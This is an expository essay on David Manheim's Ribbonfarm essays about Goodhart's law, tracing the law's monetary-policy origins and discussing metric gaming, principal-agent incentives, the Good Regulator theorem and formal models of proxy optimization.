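# David Manheim's early essays on Goodhart's law and the difficulty of measurement

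## Goodhart's law and Manheim's writing before 2018

Goodhart's law is the claim that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The British economist Charles Goodhart made it in 1975 as an aside about monetary policy, and people have since applied it to schools, companies and AI systems. David Manheim, then a doctoral student in policy analysis, took the law as the starting point for a group of essays he published on the blog Ribbonfarm in 2016 and 2017. He wanted to know why organizations that rely on metrics so often drift from their original goals.

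### A money-supply relationship that broke

When Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, economists were arguing about how far the money supply drives the economy. The monetarists, with Milton Friedman at their head, thought it mattered a great deal. Much of the argument came down to the demand for money: how much money households and firms want to hold at a given level of income and interest rates. If that amount is predictable, a central bank can start from the growth in incomes it wants and work back to the money supply that goes with it. In simplified form the relationship is

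$$\log M = a + b \log Y - c\,r$$

where $M$ is the stock of money, $Y$ is total income in current prices, $r$ is the interest rate, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants that economists estimate from past data. People hold more money when their incomes rise. They hold less when interest rates rise, because other assets then pay better. With a good estimate of $c$, a central bank knows how far it must raise interest rates to slow the growth of money.

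The Bank assigned Goodhart to estimate this relationship for Britain. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the 1970 results looked encouraging. The relationship seemed quite stable both for M1, or narrow money, which is mostly cash and current accounts, and for £M3, or broad money, which adds deposits that pay interest. The Bank chose £M3 as its main gauge of monetary conditions. The big British banks had worked under more or less continuous lending limits since 1939. The Bank saw a stable demand for money as a reason to drop those limits and steer by interest rates alone, and it did so in 1971.

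Lending and £M3 then grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain. The equation failed within a couple of years of Goodhart estimating it, although M1 remained predictable. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the failure to the reform itself, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering rates close to those in the money markets. A rise in market rates had previously drawn money out of deposits, but now deposit rates rose too. At one point, some well-placed borrowers could arguably make a profit by taking out a bank loan and depositing the money, which increased £M3 without anyone buying anything.

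Other countries had similar trouble. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted, Goodhart recalls that central banks tended to pick whichever version of the money supply had tracked incomes most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the versions the central banks had picked failed worst. The oil shock and the property boom and bust of those years could explain some general decay, but not why the chosen versions did worse than the rest. The way the central banks chose could not explain this either. A series picked for its excellent record usually does worse afterwards, but that effect alone should pull it down toward the others, not below them.

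Britain is still a slightly awkward illustration of Goodhart's law. No bank had any reason to push £M3 up or down for its own sake. The end of the lending limits changed the banks' behavior, and the Bank had defended that reform with the same equation that then failed. Not every regularity collapsed, either. The surge in £M3 and its later slowdown came before those in inflation, and most British monetarists took this as proof that broad money was the right thing to watch. The tighter relationship between money, incomes and interest rates, which the Bank had meant to use to guide policy, did break down.

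Goodhart turned the pattern into a joke for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1975. He wrote, "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The usual source for the line is now a reprint of the conference paper, Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*. In his 1997 memoir, he dropped "tend to" and wrote that a regularity a government relies on "will collapse". He says the law was a throwaway line that rested on some limited observation rather than any deeper analysis.

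### Campbell, Lucas and Strathern

The American social scientist Donald T. Campbell reached an idea similar to Goodhart's. Campbell's law is the claim that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it comes under "corruption pressures" and the more it distorts the social process it is meant to monitor. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, treats the two findings as independent and thinks Campbell's probably came first.

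Manheim uses a classroom example to distinguish Goodhart's law from Campbell's. Students who sit near the front tend to get better grades. A teacher who notices this and moves the weakest students to the front will probably see the pattern vanish, because sitting in front was a sign of motivation more than a cause of good grades. This is the kind of breakdown Goodhart had in mind, since nobody has cheated and the grades are as accurate as before. If a teacher instead announces that part of the grade will depend on where students sit, they will compete for the front row, and grades will become a worse guide to who has learned what, which is the kind of breakdown Campbell described. The first teacher needs a better idea of what causes good grades, while the second has to think about how students will respond to the rule.

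The American economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships economists estimate under one policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, because people change their behavior when the policy changes. Goodhart thinks his own law includes the core of this argument, known as the Lucas critique, but covers more, because authorities that set a target also want to be seen to hit it. They may change their own conduct to do so, or ignore it when the people they regulate manipulate the figures. This addition makes his view similar to Campbell's.

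The best-known version is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is much easier to remember than Goodhart's version, but it is a different claim. Goodhart was writing about a relationship between two quantities, either of which might remain perfectly accurate, while Strathern wrote that the measure itself always stops being a good one.

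The writer Dan Davies objects to the change in *goodhart as epistemologist*. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and the temperature is no worse a measure for that. The number of smallpox infections is a very good guide to whether an eradication campaign is winning. For Davies, Goodhart's trouble comes from targeting something you believe to be related to what you care about, when you should target the thing itself. (He names the money supply in question as M0, a narrower quantity, where Goodhart's own account has £M3, but the argument does not depend on it.)

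Davies's objection to Strathern's sentence is right if the sentence is read literally, but it is less reassuring when the numbers come from people rather than instruments such as thermometers. Campbell's law applies to a district health officer whose job depends on a low smallpox count, even though the count is exactly the right thing to target. Davies himself allows that gaming is a wider and messier problem than the one Goodhart described.

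### Measures, metrics and agents

In *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard*, Manheim gave his own paraphrase of the law: "When a measure becomes a metric, it ceases to be a good measure." Three months later, in *Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals*, he admitted that this had been a cheat, quoted Goodhart's original wording, and wrote that Campbell probably deserved more of the credit for the law as people now cite it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a later paper on AI by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), also includes the original wording in a footnote.

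The word "metric" remained after the correction, and it is broader than "target". In Manheim's usage, a measure is a number that describes some feature of a system before anyone acts on it, and a metric is a measure that somebody uses to make decisions or give rewards. If a ministry hands out school funding according to exam results, those results are a metric even if the ministry never names a score it wants.

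Exam results are also a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal they cannot measure directly, in this case learning. £M3 was similar to a proxy, except that statisticians can measure the goal, inflation. The Bank of England wanted an intermediate quantity that it could manage.

Much of what Manheim has to say about metrics concerns people who work for other people. A principal, such as an employer, wants something done. An agent, such as an employee, does it, and has goals of their own. Getting the agent to pursue the principal's goals is what economists call the principal-agent problem. Manheim credits the economist Stephen Ross with first formalizing the standard remedy, which is to combine a base payment with a bonus that depends on some measure of success:

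$$w = s + b\,m$$

Here $w$ is the agent's pay, $s$ is the salary, $m$ is the measure and $b$ is the bonus for each unit of it.

Suppose a software firm pays a salesperson $3,000 a month plus $100 for each contract signed. The owner can count contracts but cannot see how hard the salesperson works or how honestly they describe the product. Because of the bonus, the salesperson earns more by spending an extra hour on phone calls, and the owner gets more contracts.

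But the owner wants customers who stay. Suppose an hour's work can bring in either one customer who will stay for years or two who will cancel within the month. The bonus pays 100 dollars for the first and 200 for the second. Raising $b$ gives the salesperson more reason to work and also more reason to pursue customers who will soon cancel. The owner could pay the bonus only on contracts still running after a year, which is closer to the goal. But then the salesperson waits a year for the money, and loses it if a good customer goes bankrupt.

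The Bank of England was in a position similar to the owner's, although it did not employ the commercial banks. It could see a few totals, and the firms it dealt with had their own reasons for acting. Manheim uses the word "regulator" for anyone, whether a central bank or a manager, who chooses the metric and acts on the system through it.

### Manheim and Ribbonfarm

Manheim came to these questions from finance and policy analysis. In *Prescientific Organizational Theory* he recalls losing a junior job at an investment bank at the start of the 2008 recession. By about 2012 he was a student at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organization. He received his doctorate from its Pardee RAND Graduate School in 2018. His dissertation was on the value of information, meaning how much learning something before choosing is worth to a decision-maker. This is close to the subject of the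 essays, since a measurement is worth paying for only if it improves some decision.

Two of his teachers also influenced the essays. In *The Future of Compromise*, he describes the work of Robert Lempert, one of his professors, and Steven Popper, who sat on his dissertation committee, on ways to reach decisions when people disagree about both the future and what they want from it. By the time of *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023), a later version of his paper on designing metrics, Manheim was at the Technion in Haifa and at the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, also in Israel.

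Ribbonfarm was an independent blog of long essays. Venkatesh Rao started it in July 2007 and retired it in November 2024, after 1,133 posts, according to Ribbonfarm's *History*. Until 2019 its tagline was "Experiments in refactored perception", a programmer's joke about rewriting the way one sees the world. The blog often covered organizations. "The Gervais Principle" (2009), which made the blog well known, presents a theory of office life that Rao drew from the television comedy *The Office*.

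Another of Rao's posts, "A Big Little Idea Called Legibility" (2010), discussed the political scientist James C. Scott's concept of legibility. A system is legible when someone in charge can see it as a whole from above, as a manager sees a company in its organization chart. Manheim relies on the concept from his first essay onward.

Ribbonfarm's *Complete 2016 Roundup* (2016) counts 57 posts for that year, 42 of them long essays, and a little over half a million visitors. Manheim's contributions suit the place. They are discursive and full of jokes, he moves from *Alice in Wonderland* to control theory within one essay, and he usually sketches the mathematics or leaves it out. He published five essays there between March 2016 and February 2017:

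- 17 March 2016, *Go Corporate or Go Home*: growing companies give up flexibility for a structure that their managers can see and control.
- 9 June 2016, *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard*: a single number cannot stand in for a complex system once people act on it.
- 29 September 2016, *Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals*: numbers that are easy to collect take over where an organization has not worked out what it wants.
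- 19 October 2016, *The Future of Compromise*: groups whose members want different things can sometimes still find a decision they all accept.
- 21 February 2017, *Prescientific Organizational Theory*: management theories have failed one after another, and a practitioner does better with several flawed ones than with one.

The essays form a loose series. Manheim wrote the September essay as a follow-up to the June one. In both, he assumed that whoever is in charge has a coherent set of goals, but he dropped that assumption in October.

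## The June 2016 essay: why a metric cannot stand in for a complex system

Manheim begins the June 2016 essay with a story about his three-year-old son, who wanted to know whether a piece of paper would fit in an envelope. Manheim tried to show him how to measure the width of each, but the boy could only compare the two objects directly, not by using numbers. He tried putting the paper in the envelope, and it did not fit. Adults also have to learn to measure, and Manheim asks why they bother. His answer on Ribbonfarm is that a measurement can replace intuition, which is often wrong, or trust, which is often misplaced, and that it makes complex systems simple enough to handle.

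### What measurement replaces

People credit the management writer Peter Drucker with the line "If you can't measure it, you can't manage it." Manheim points out that managers deal with unmeasured things all the time, and that some experts do very well without numbers. The psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters who made good decisions fast by recognizing the kind of situation they were in. Daniel Kahneman, also a psychologist, was known for his work on the errors that intuition produces. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), the two agreed that intuition deserves trust when the environment is predictable and the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. They also agreed that experts' confidence in a judgment is a poor guide to whether it is right.

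So people cannot rely on intuition to tell them where they need numbers, and Manheim advises against trying. He is drawn to Douglas Hubbard's view, in *How to Measure Anything*, that even an imprecise measurement is worth having if it adds to what you knew, and that the biggest gains come where nobody has measured before. But measuring takes time and money, sometimes more than the better decision is worth. Hubbard's method for estimating in advance whether a measurement is worthwhile is fairly complex, and Manheim admits he has no simple answer of his own.

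Using metrics to replace trust has a similar problem. An applicant's sales figures save an employer from relying on the applicant's word, but only if the employer trusts the figures. Manheim thinks the US Food and Drug Administration handles this well with drug trials because it checks what the companies submit. Where checking is hard, organizations tend to choose numbers that are easy to verify over useful ones. Testing companies avoid this problem by dividing the work. Some people watch the candidates, others grade papers without knowing whose they are, and the question writers have no stake in the results. This is expensive and creates another complex system to run.

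Manheim worries most about complexity. Before modern measurement, a system could not grow much beyond what the people in it could understand. Metrics let it grow well past the point where intuition or personal trust would help, and by then nobody can run it without them. The people in the system also respond to the metrics, so a metric changes the system it was meant to summarize.

### Lost dimensions

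Manheim thinks metrics fail in this way because they leave out most of the system, because they leave out what causes what, and because people then mistake them for the goal. He illustrates the loss of detail with an economy of $n$ people and $g$ kinds of goods. A full description of who gets what takes

$$(n-1)\,g$$

numbers, since the last person gets whatever the others leave. With three people and two goods, say apples and oranges, that makes four numbers: the apples and the oranges that each of the first two people receives. Each of the three then puts a value on the result, which makes three numbers. An economist who adds these up to get "social utility" has one.

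Adding up the three people's valuations necessarily hides how the value is divided among them. If they value one distribution at 5, 5 and 5, and another at 15, 0 and 0, both total 15, and a planner who maximizes the total has no reason to prefer either.

Manheim goes further. He cites Arrow's theorem as proof that no correct metric exists and that "there's no way to distribute things fairly." The economist Kenneth Arrow asked how a group could turn its members' rankings of some options into a single ranking. With three or more options, he proved, no procedure can meet all of the following conditions, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out:

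- It works whatever the members' rankings are.
- It always produces a consistent order, with no cycles.
- It ranks one option above another if everyone does.
- No one member's preferences always prevail.
- Its ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

This does not establish Manheim's conclusion. Arrow's theorem covers only procedures that use rankings alone. A planner who can compare one person's gain with another's loss can add up utilities and get a consistent order, so the theorem does not apply to the metric Manheim mocks. Arrow did think such sums were meaningless, because he saw no way to compare utility between two minds. That is a serious objection to social utility, but it is one of his reasons for setting up the problem as he did, and the theorem does not prove it. Late in life he also accepted that his framework had left out another possibility,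 having people grade the options. If an odd number of people grade on a shared scale from "excellent" to "terrible", ranking the options by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, once they are restated for grades.

The claim about fairness is even harder to derive from Arrow's theorem. If all three people receive equal shares of the apples and oranges, nobody has reason to envy anyone else. Under standard assumptions about their tastes, they can then trade at common prices to reach a division where nobody envies anyone else and no further trade would benefit everyone.

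Arrow's last condition prevents the ranking from taking this kind of fairness into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the economist Marc Fleurbaey in which Ann has ten apples and two oranges and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. To find out whether either envies the other, you have to ask how they would feel if they swapped baskets. But the swap is a third option, and under Arrow's condition you can't consider it when you compare the present division with some other one.

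Manheim is half joking in this passage, and he does not need the theorem. He says that systems outside economics usually have no proven impossibility results but still lose dimensions. The two distributions that both total 15 are enough to show the loss, though it matters only to a planner who cares about equality, since the total is the right number for a planner who cares about nothing else.

### Ignored causes

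For the trouble with causes Manheim borrows a teaching example from the statistician Cosma Shalizi, in Carnegie Mellon University's *Causal Modeling, Especially Graphical Causal Models* (2011). Students take a course called 401 and then one called 402. Shalizi draws the influences on their grades as a graph with these arrows:

- The amount learned in 401 affects the quality of work in 401 and the grade in 402.
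- Enjoyment of statistics affects the quality of work in 401 and the effort put into 402.
- The current workload affects the effort put into 402.
- The effort put into 402 affects the grade in 402.
- The quality of work in 401 affects the grade in 401.

No arrow leaves the grade in 401. It still predicts the grade in 402, because students who learned a lot and enjoy the subject tend to do well in both courses. Suppose the 402 class averages 75 points, and the students who got an A in 401 average 85. If the department now gives everyone an A in 401, the 402 average stays at 75. In the notation Shalizi uses, with $Y$ for the grade in 402 and $X$ for the grade in 401,

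$$P(Y \mid X = \text{A}) \neq P(Y), \qquad P(Y \mid do(X = \text{A})) = P(Y)$$

The left side involves selecting the students who happened to earn an A. On the right, $do$ means that someone sets the grade. To find the effect, you delete the arrows leading into $X$, fix its value, and follow any arrows leading out of it. In this case, there are no arrows leading out.

Manheim's definition of a cause is slightly too narrow. He says that A causes B if B changes when you manipulate A and hold everything else fixed, including things that would normally change. Taken literally, this rules out workload as a cause of the grade, because workload affects the grade only through effort. Yet he lists a lighter workload among the things that would help. Shalizi's procedure avoids this problem by letting the effects of a change pass through the graph.

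Manheim concludes that grade inflation makes students feel better and teaches them nothing, but in real schools the effects depend on how teachers inflate grades. *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) measured how generously individual high school teachers in Los Angeles and Maryland grade. Students of teachers who inflated grades across the board scored lower on later tests, were less likely to finish high school or enroll in college, and earned less. For a teacher one standard deviation more generous than average, the paper estimates a loss of $213,872 in students' lifetime earnings for each year of teaching. When teachers were only more willing to give a passing grade, fewer of their students repeated a year, more graduated, and there was little long-run harm.

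So Manheim was right to warn against inflating grades, but a real grade does affect other things. A pass moves a student up a year, and an easy A may lead a student to work less, though that is only one possible explanation for the lower scores.

Manheim also writes that metrics with few dimensions "always ignore causality", which is too strong. A drug trial can produce a single number, the difference in recovery between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, and that number carries causal information because patients are assigned to the two groups at random. Manheim can fairly say that nobody can tell from a number alone whether it carries such information. A student's workload and their grade in 401 are both single numbers, and you need the graph to see that lowering the workload will help but raising the grade will not.

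### When the score becomes the goal

Manheim says none of this would matter much if people remembered that a metric is only a number. He calls forgetting this reification, which means treating an abstraction as if it were the thing it stands for. He compares it to optical illusions in which people see a triangle that nobody has drawn. His example from measurement is IQ. Average scores on intelligence tests rose for decades, and it is easy to conclude that people became more intelligent. That mistake is fairly harmless as long as nobody uses the scores to make decisions.

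Using a metric in place of a complex system does harm once a rule depends on the metric. Schools care about test scores as a sign of learning, until the scores determine who graduates. Investors care about bond ratings as a sign of how likely a borrower is to default, until the ratings determine how much capital a bank must hold. Bank regulators care about capital as a sign that the bank is solvent, until they write a required level into their rules. Manheim doesn't spell out the consequences, but a bank that can hold less capital against highly rated bonds has a reason to look for bonds that are riskier than their ratings, because those pay more.

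He brings the three failures together in the case of teachers. A school wants its pupils to learn mathematics and reading, so it rewards teachers for results, which is the usual answer to the principal-agent problem. It needs a number to measure those results and uses test scores. The scores depend on much more than skill in the subject, so a teacher has many ways of raising them. Manheim's example is a trick for multiple-choice questions. A pupil asked to solve $3x + 4 = 19$, with 3, 4, 5 and 6 as the possible answers, can try each one and find that 5 works without knowing how to solve an equation. The score goes up, and the school is satisfied because it has come to think of the score as learning.

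Reification helps explain why the people in charge, here the school, keep a bad metric, but it explains less about the teachers. A teacher can knowingly ruin the metric by drilling pupils in this trick to earn the bonus. One reader of the essay, an analyst who was setting up performance pay for a large group of doctors, commented that the doctors had designed the scoring system themselves and immediately began gaming it for surprisingly little money. They also did not trust the data, so they are unlikely to have mistaken the score for good medicine.

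Manheim gives two more examples, both about algorithms. When Facebook uses a metric for user engagement, its system starts to favor sensational junk. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci had concluded from this that algorithms are not neutral. Manheim disagrees, arguing that the tool is neutral and the bias comes from the metric someone gives it. He writes that a metric for reducing reoffending among convicts similarly creates racial bias because it leaves out fairness.

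He gives no evidence for either example beyond a link. The second shows what happens when a metric omits something people care about, which is not really a case of Goodhart's law. A score could predict reoffending just as well after the courts adopt it as before, and still be unfair. The Facebook example is closer to Goodhart's law, because publishers who see what gets promoted can produce more of it.

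### When the measure is the goal

Manheim writes that a measure "is never the thing we care about". Dan Davies, who had already used the examples of a thermostat and a smallpox count to object to the popular wording of Goodhart's law, disagrees. In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* (2026), he adds that Goodhart advised on the drafting of New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting, so Goodhart can hardly have believed that every target ruins its measure. Davies thinks the law applies only to proxies, so a manager can avoid it by specifying the output they want and the resources available, and leaving the rest to the people who do the work. He sees "teaching to the test" as a failure to test for the right thing.

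The best answer came from one of his readers, who pointed out that nobody can count smallpox cases. Officials can only count the cases that someone detects or reports, and they can lower either number without preventing any infections. The eradication campaign ran into this kind of problem. D. A. Henderson, who led it, recalls in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* that case reports in India passed through a hierarchy of offices, which usually delayed and sometimes changed them. The campaign then sent 130,000 health workers to search every village, and later every house. At first they found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. Little more than 18 months after the first search, they found India's last case.

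Henderson does not say that anyone altered the reports to hit a target, so this does not prove Campbell's law. The campaign also never had to change its aim, which supports Davies. But the number that reached headquarters was only a proxy for the true count, and a bad one until someone checked. The gap is even harder to close in a school, because no test covers everything people want from an education. Davies himself says his argument works "in a purist kind of way", and that hardly any manager has a completely trustworthy unit to delegate to.

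### How much harm a widening gap does

Manheim stated his general claim more precisely in the comments on Ribbonfarm than in the essay itself. He told a reader that unless a metric represents the system exactly, there will be a gap between metric and goal, that the gap "will widen as the system finds ways to optimize for the metric", and that no amount of analysis can prevent this. The essay ends on the same point, that with metrics "you can't be careful enough". Near the beginning, though, he says that the world seems on the whole to have improved wherever metrics have spread.

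The two are compatible, because a gap can widen while the goal improves. If test scores rise by ten points and learning by the equivalent of six, the gap grows by four points, but the pupils have still learned more. Manheim does not say when the goal starts to fall.

Some later mathematical work does. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as the goal plus an error, $M = G + \xi$, and ask what happens to $G$ when someone keeps only the options with the highest $M$. Suppose the goal and the error are independent and both follow a bell curve around zero. For a high cutoff $m$, the average value of the goal among the options that pass is then roughly

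$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\xi)}\; m$$

If the goal has four times the variance of the error, the fraction is 0.8. Raising the cutoff from 10 to 20 then raises the goal from about 8 to about 16, and the gap between measure and goal from about 2 to about 4. As the cutoff rises, the correlation between measure and goal among the options that pass falls toward zero, so the measure stops being a good one, but raising the cutoff further still raises the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case.

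The result changes if very large errors are more common than a bell curve allows. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the options with the very highest measures are there mostly because of error, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that among them a higher measure goes with a lower goal. If a measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal and bell-curve errors, their formula allows selecting roughly the best one in fifty billion before the correlation breaks down. With power-law errors, they advise against selecting more narrowly than the top 14 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, so Manheim's last line is only a slight exaggeration for measures of this kind.

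The goal can get worse as the measure rises if the worst options also have the largest errors, as when the firms with the least real profit inflate their accounts the most. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct such a case, in which the goal falls to its minimum.

In these models someone picks from a fixed set of options, whereas Manheim's teachers and doctors come up with new ones, which probably makes his case stronger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that when an algorithm changes its users' behavior, the feedback may produce the large errors that cause the damage.

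In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth leaves out chance and considers only lost dimensions. He uses a model by the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the world has many features, resources are limited, and the proxy covers only some of the features. Maximizing the proxy eventually drives every feature it omits to its lowest possible level. As long as one of them is above that level, someone can reduce it a little, shift the freed resources to a feature the proxy includes, and get a higher score.

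In Neth's example, people care equally about happiness, $x$, and beauty, $y$. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to combinations where $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best combination is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximizing a metric that counts only happiness gives 4.25 of it and no beauty. This reduces the total if people started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, but improves it if they started with 2 of each, for a total of 4.

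The proxy in this model does harm by leaving out beauty, not by being a single number, since the true value is a single number too. Neth concludes that maximizing a proxy will eventually make things worse than they were at the start if some omitted feature matters so much that losing it would outweigh any possible gain. He thinks this is often true. But the result is only about the long run, and a proxy can still be the better choice if finding out what really matters and pursuing it would lose more value than it gains. In the example, doing so is worthwhile only if it uses up less than about 2.4 in value, the difference between 6.64 and 4.25.

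This partly explains how metrics can have improved the world and still be dangerous. A society that starts with little of anything gains from pushing hard to increase what it can count, and loses later if it does not stop. Neth advises stopping when things get worse, but admits that the decline is hard to notice when nobody can measure the part that is getting worse.

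## Unclear goals in organizations, and how to design better metrics

Someone has to know what a metric was for in order to stop optimizing it before it does harm. In the June essay, Manheim wrote as if the people in charge always know this. In September 2016, again on Ribbonfarm, he wrote about organizations that have only a rough idea of what they want. He calls their goals underspecified, meaning that the people pursuing them have not stated them clearly enough to measure.

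One of Manheim's examples is his own use of Twitter. He had no particular goal there and was drawn to whatever the site counted, such as followers and retweets. A link to his work got much more "engagement" if he added a picture of an interesting passage. When he looked at the detailed figures, he saw that people were clicking on the picture to read the passage instead of following the link, so engagement was rising while fewer people read his work. This happened without anyone gaming the metric, because he had used it in place of deciding what he wanted.

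In an organization, people also have to justify their work to others, and a rising number makes that easy. In the 2023 version of his paper on metrics, Manheim uses the h-index as an example. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. The physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed it in 2005 as a measure of scientific output that anyone could easily compute from an existing database, and universities now use it in tenure decisions. But "scientific output" can mean many things, and a university that hasn't decided which of them it wants gets the one that is easy to count. A researcher who has collected useful data may then benefit more from keeping it for their next paper than from sharing it.

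A small company can manage without such numbers. In the March 2016 essay on Ribbonfarm, Manheim describes founders who keep the whole business in their heads and reward merit because they can see it. This stops working as the company grows, because the number of possible patterns of working relationships rises too fast. Six people can connect in 156 different patterns, seven in 1,044 and ten in about 12 million. (Manheim's figures are off by one person.) Nobody can foresee how hiring or moving someone will affect the network, so managers impose an organization chart in which everyone has one boss. If every manager has seven direct reports, a company of 2,801 people has only four steps from top to bottom. The chart makes the company easier to run but less flexible. Manheim also concludes that companies past the startup phase can grow only logarithmically, which does not follow. A reader objected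 that the small number of steps is what allows an organization to get large, and Manheim admitted that he had not found a good way to formalize his idea.

### Does a controller need a model?

In the September essay, Manheim explains why metrics fail. They would work, he says, for a manager who had no need of trust, simplified nothing and represented everything correctly. He reads a 1970 paper by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", as proving that nobody can control a system optimally without being able to predict it perfectly. No manager can predict a company that well, so every workable metric is a simplified model, and people with goals of their own can exploit whatever it leaves out. Employees learn how the company calculates bonuses, and drug makers learn what the Food and Drug Administration requires and look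 for the cheapest way to meet it.

Conant and Ashby proved something much narrower. In their setup a system is in some state $S$, a controller takes an action $R$, and the two together determine the outcome:

$$Z = \psi(R, S)$$

A controller is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible (so that $Z$ has the lowest possible entropy) and does not randomize needlessly. They show that the action of a good controller is then a fixed function of the state, $R = f(S)$. Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot, and a controller can heat a room, cool it or do nothing. If it sometimes heats on cold days and sometimes does nothing, the room is sometimes warm and sometimes cold. Always choosing the action that leads to the more common temperature would make the temperature more predictable. So the best controller does one thing in each kind of weather, and this rule is all that "model" means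 in the theorem.

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objected to this in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), where he calls the paper's title and summary perhaps "the most misleading" he has seen in mathematics. Under this definition, a controller that just copies its input to its output counts as a model, however complicated the system is. The proof also assumes that the controller sees the system's state perfectly, which is the hard part for any manager. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) similarly objects that the theorem covers only some good regulators. Its own version covers all of them but allows the model to be trivial.

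Wentworth also asks when a controller really would have to build a model. He finds that it must do so under four conditions:

- It has to make the best possible decisions.
- Some of its information arrives early, and it has to keep that information until it decides.
- Keeping information is costly, so it keeps as little as it can.
- Information that arrives later determines which problem it faces, and the possible problems are varied enough that any difference in its beliefs about the system would matter in at least one of them.

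The information it keeps must then be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the states of the system. A head office that knows it will only have to decide about sales can throw away everything that has no bearing on sales, but if it doesn't know what it will have to decide, it can't tell what is safe to throw away. This result fits Manheim's subject better than the original theorem does, because an organization with an unclear goal has a similar problem when it chooses what to measure.

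Manheim's main argument doesn't need either version of the theorem. Both are about optimal control, and a manager can do well without reaching the optimum. A household thermostat keeps a room comfortable by measuring only the room's temperature, without any information about the weather or the walls. This counts against Manheim's rule that you cannot control a system unless you can model it well enough to predict it. The theorem also doesn't cover people, who can study the controls and change their behavior in response, so its proof can't establish anything about exploitation.

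The exploitation argument works if a metric omits something that matters to the goal and people can gain by changing what it omits. Manheim goes too far when he says that agents can exploit any simplification in a model. For example, a sales commission doesn't account for the weather, but salespeople can't exploit that omission because they can't change the weather.

He puts the point more precisely in statistical terms. A metric may be an unbiased estimate of the goal across everything people could do, and still be biased across the things they choose to do once someone rewards the metric. Suppose a company scores its help-desk staff partly on how many calls they finish, and there are three ways to do the job:

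| Way of working | Value to the company | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Get rid of difficult callers | 2 | 6 |
| Read from the script | 5 | 4 |
| Solve the caller's problem | 8 | 5 |

The average value and the average score are both 5, so the errors cancel out. But a worker who wants the highest score gets rid of difficult callers, and the score for doing that is 4 higher than its value.

Manheim concludes that Goodhart's law is "in a sense" just the principal-agent problem applied to regulation. That describes the help desk well, but it leaves out cases where nobody responds to a reward, such as his later example of the teacher who moves weak students to the front row.

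### Partners who share what they produce

Manheim thanks the AI researcher Abram Demski for pointing out Daniel Scholten's introduction to Conant and Ashby's theorem a couple of years earlier, which started this essay's line of thought. He also credits Demski with raising the economist Bengt Holmström's theorem on teams.

Suppose two partners put in efforts $e_1$ and $e_2$, produce $e_1 + e_2$ in total, and split it equally. Effort $e$ costs the person who makes it $e^2/2$. The first partner therefore chooses $e_1$ to maximize

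$$\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} - \frac{e_1^2}{2}$$

which gives $e_1 = 0.5$, and the second does the same. Together they produce 1 at a cost of 0.25, for a surplus of 0.75. If each had chosen an effort of 1, they would have produced 2 at a cost of 1, for a surplus of 1. Each stops early because half of anything extra goes to the other.

Changing the split does not solve this. To choose the right effort, each partner would have to receive the full value of an extra unit of output, but the partners have to share that value. Holmström proved that if a team divides exactly what it produces, no division makes the efficient efforts an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only their own effort.

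The partners can avoid this problem if they don't have to share all the output among themselves. An outsider could pay each partner 1 if output reaches 2, and keep all the output otherwise. A partner who expects the other to work fully then earns 0.5, after the cost of effort, by also working fully, and can't earn anything by doing less. But a partner who expects the other to do nothing will also do nothing. The outsider also gains if output falls just short of 2.

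Manheim describes Holmström's theorem as being about people "carving a fixed pie", and suggests avoiding the problem by giving them a way to make the pie bigger. This gets the result wrong, because the partners in the example already have a pie that grows with their effort, and they still work too little.

### A shared mission

Manheim's remedy is still a reasonable one, for a different reason. He takes it from the political scientist James Q. Wilson, whose book *Bureaucracy* has the idea of a mission: a shared understanding of the organization's purpose that leads its staff to act as its head would have acted in their place. In the example, suppose each partner gives the other's gains and costs a weight $\alpha$ compared with their own. Each then chooses an effort of

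$$e = \frac{1 + \alpha}{2}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, effort rises to 0.75 and the surplus to about 0.94. If each partner cares about the other's result as much as their own, they reach the full surplus of 1. A mission of this kind works by changing what people want and doesn't require a new rule for dividing the money.

Wilson's account also helps show where a mission is most useful. He asks whether managers can observe what their staff do and whether they can observe the results. If they can observe neither well, they have little to base rewards on. Manheim thinks this is why education was such an easy target for his June essay.

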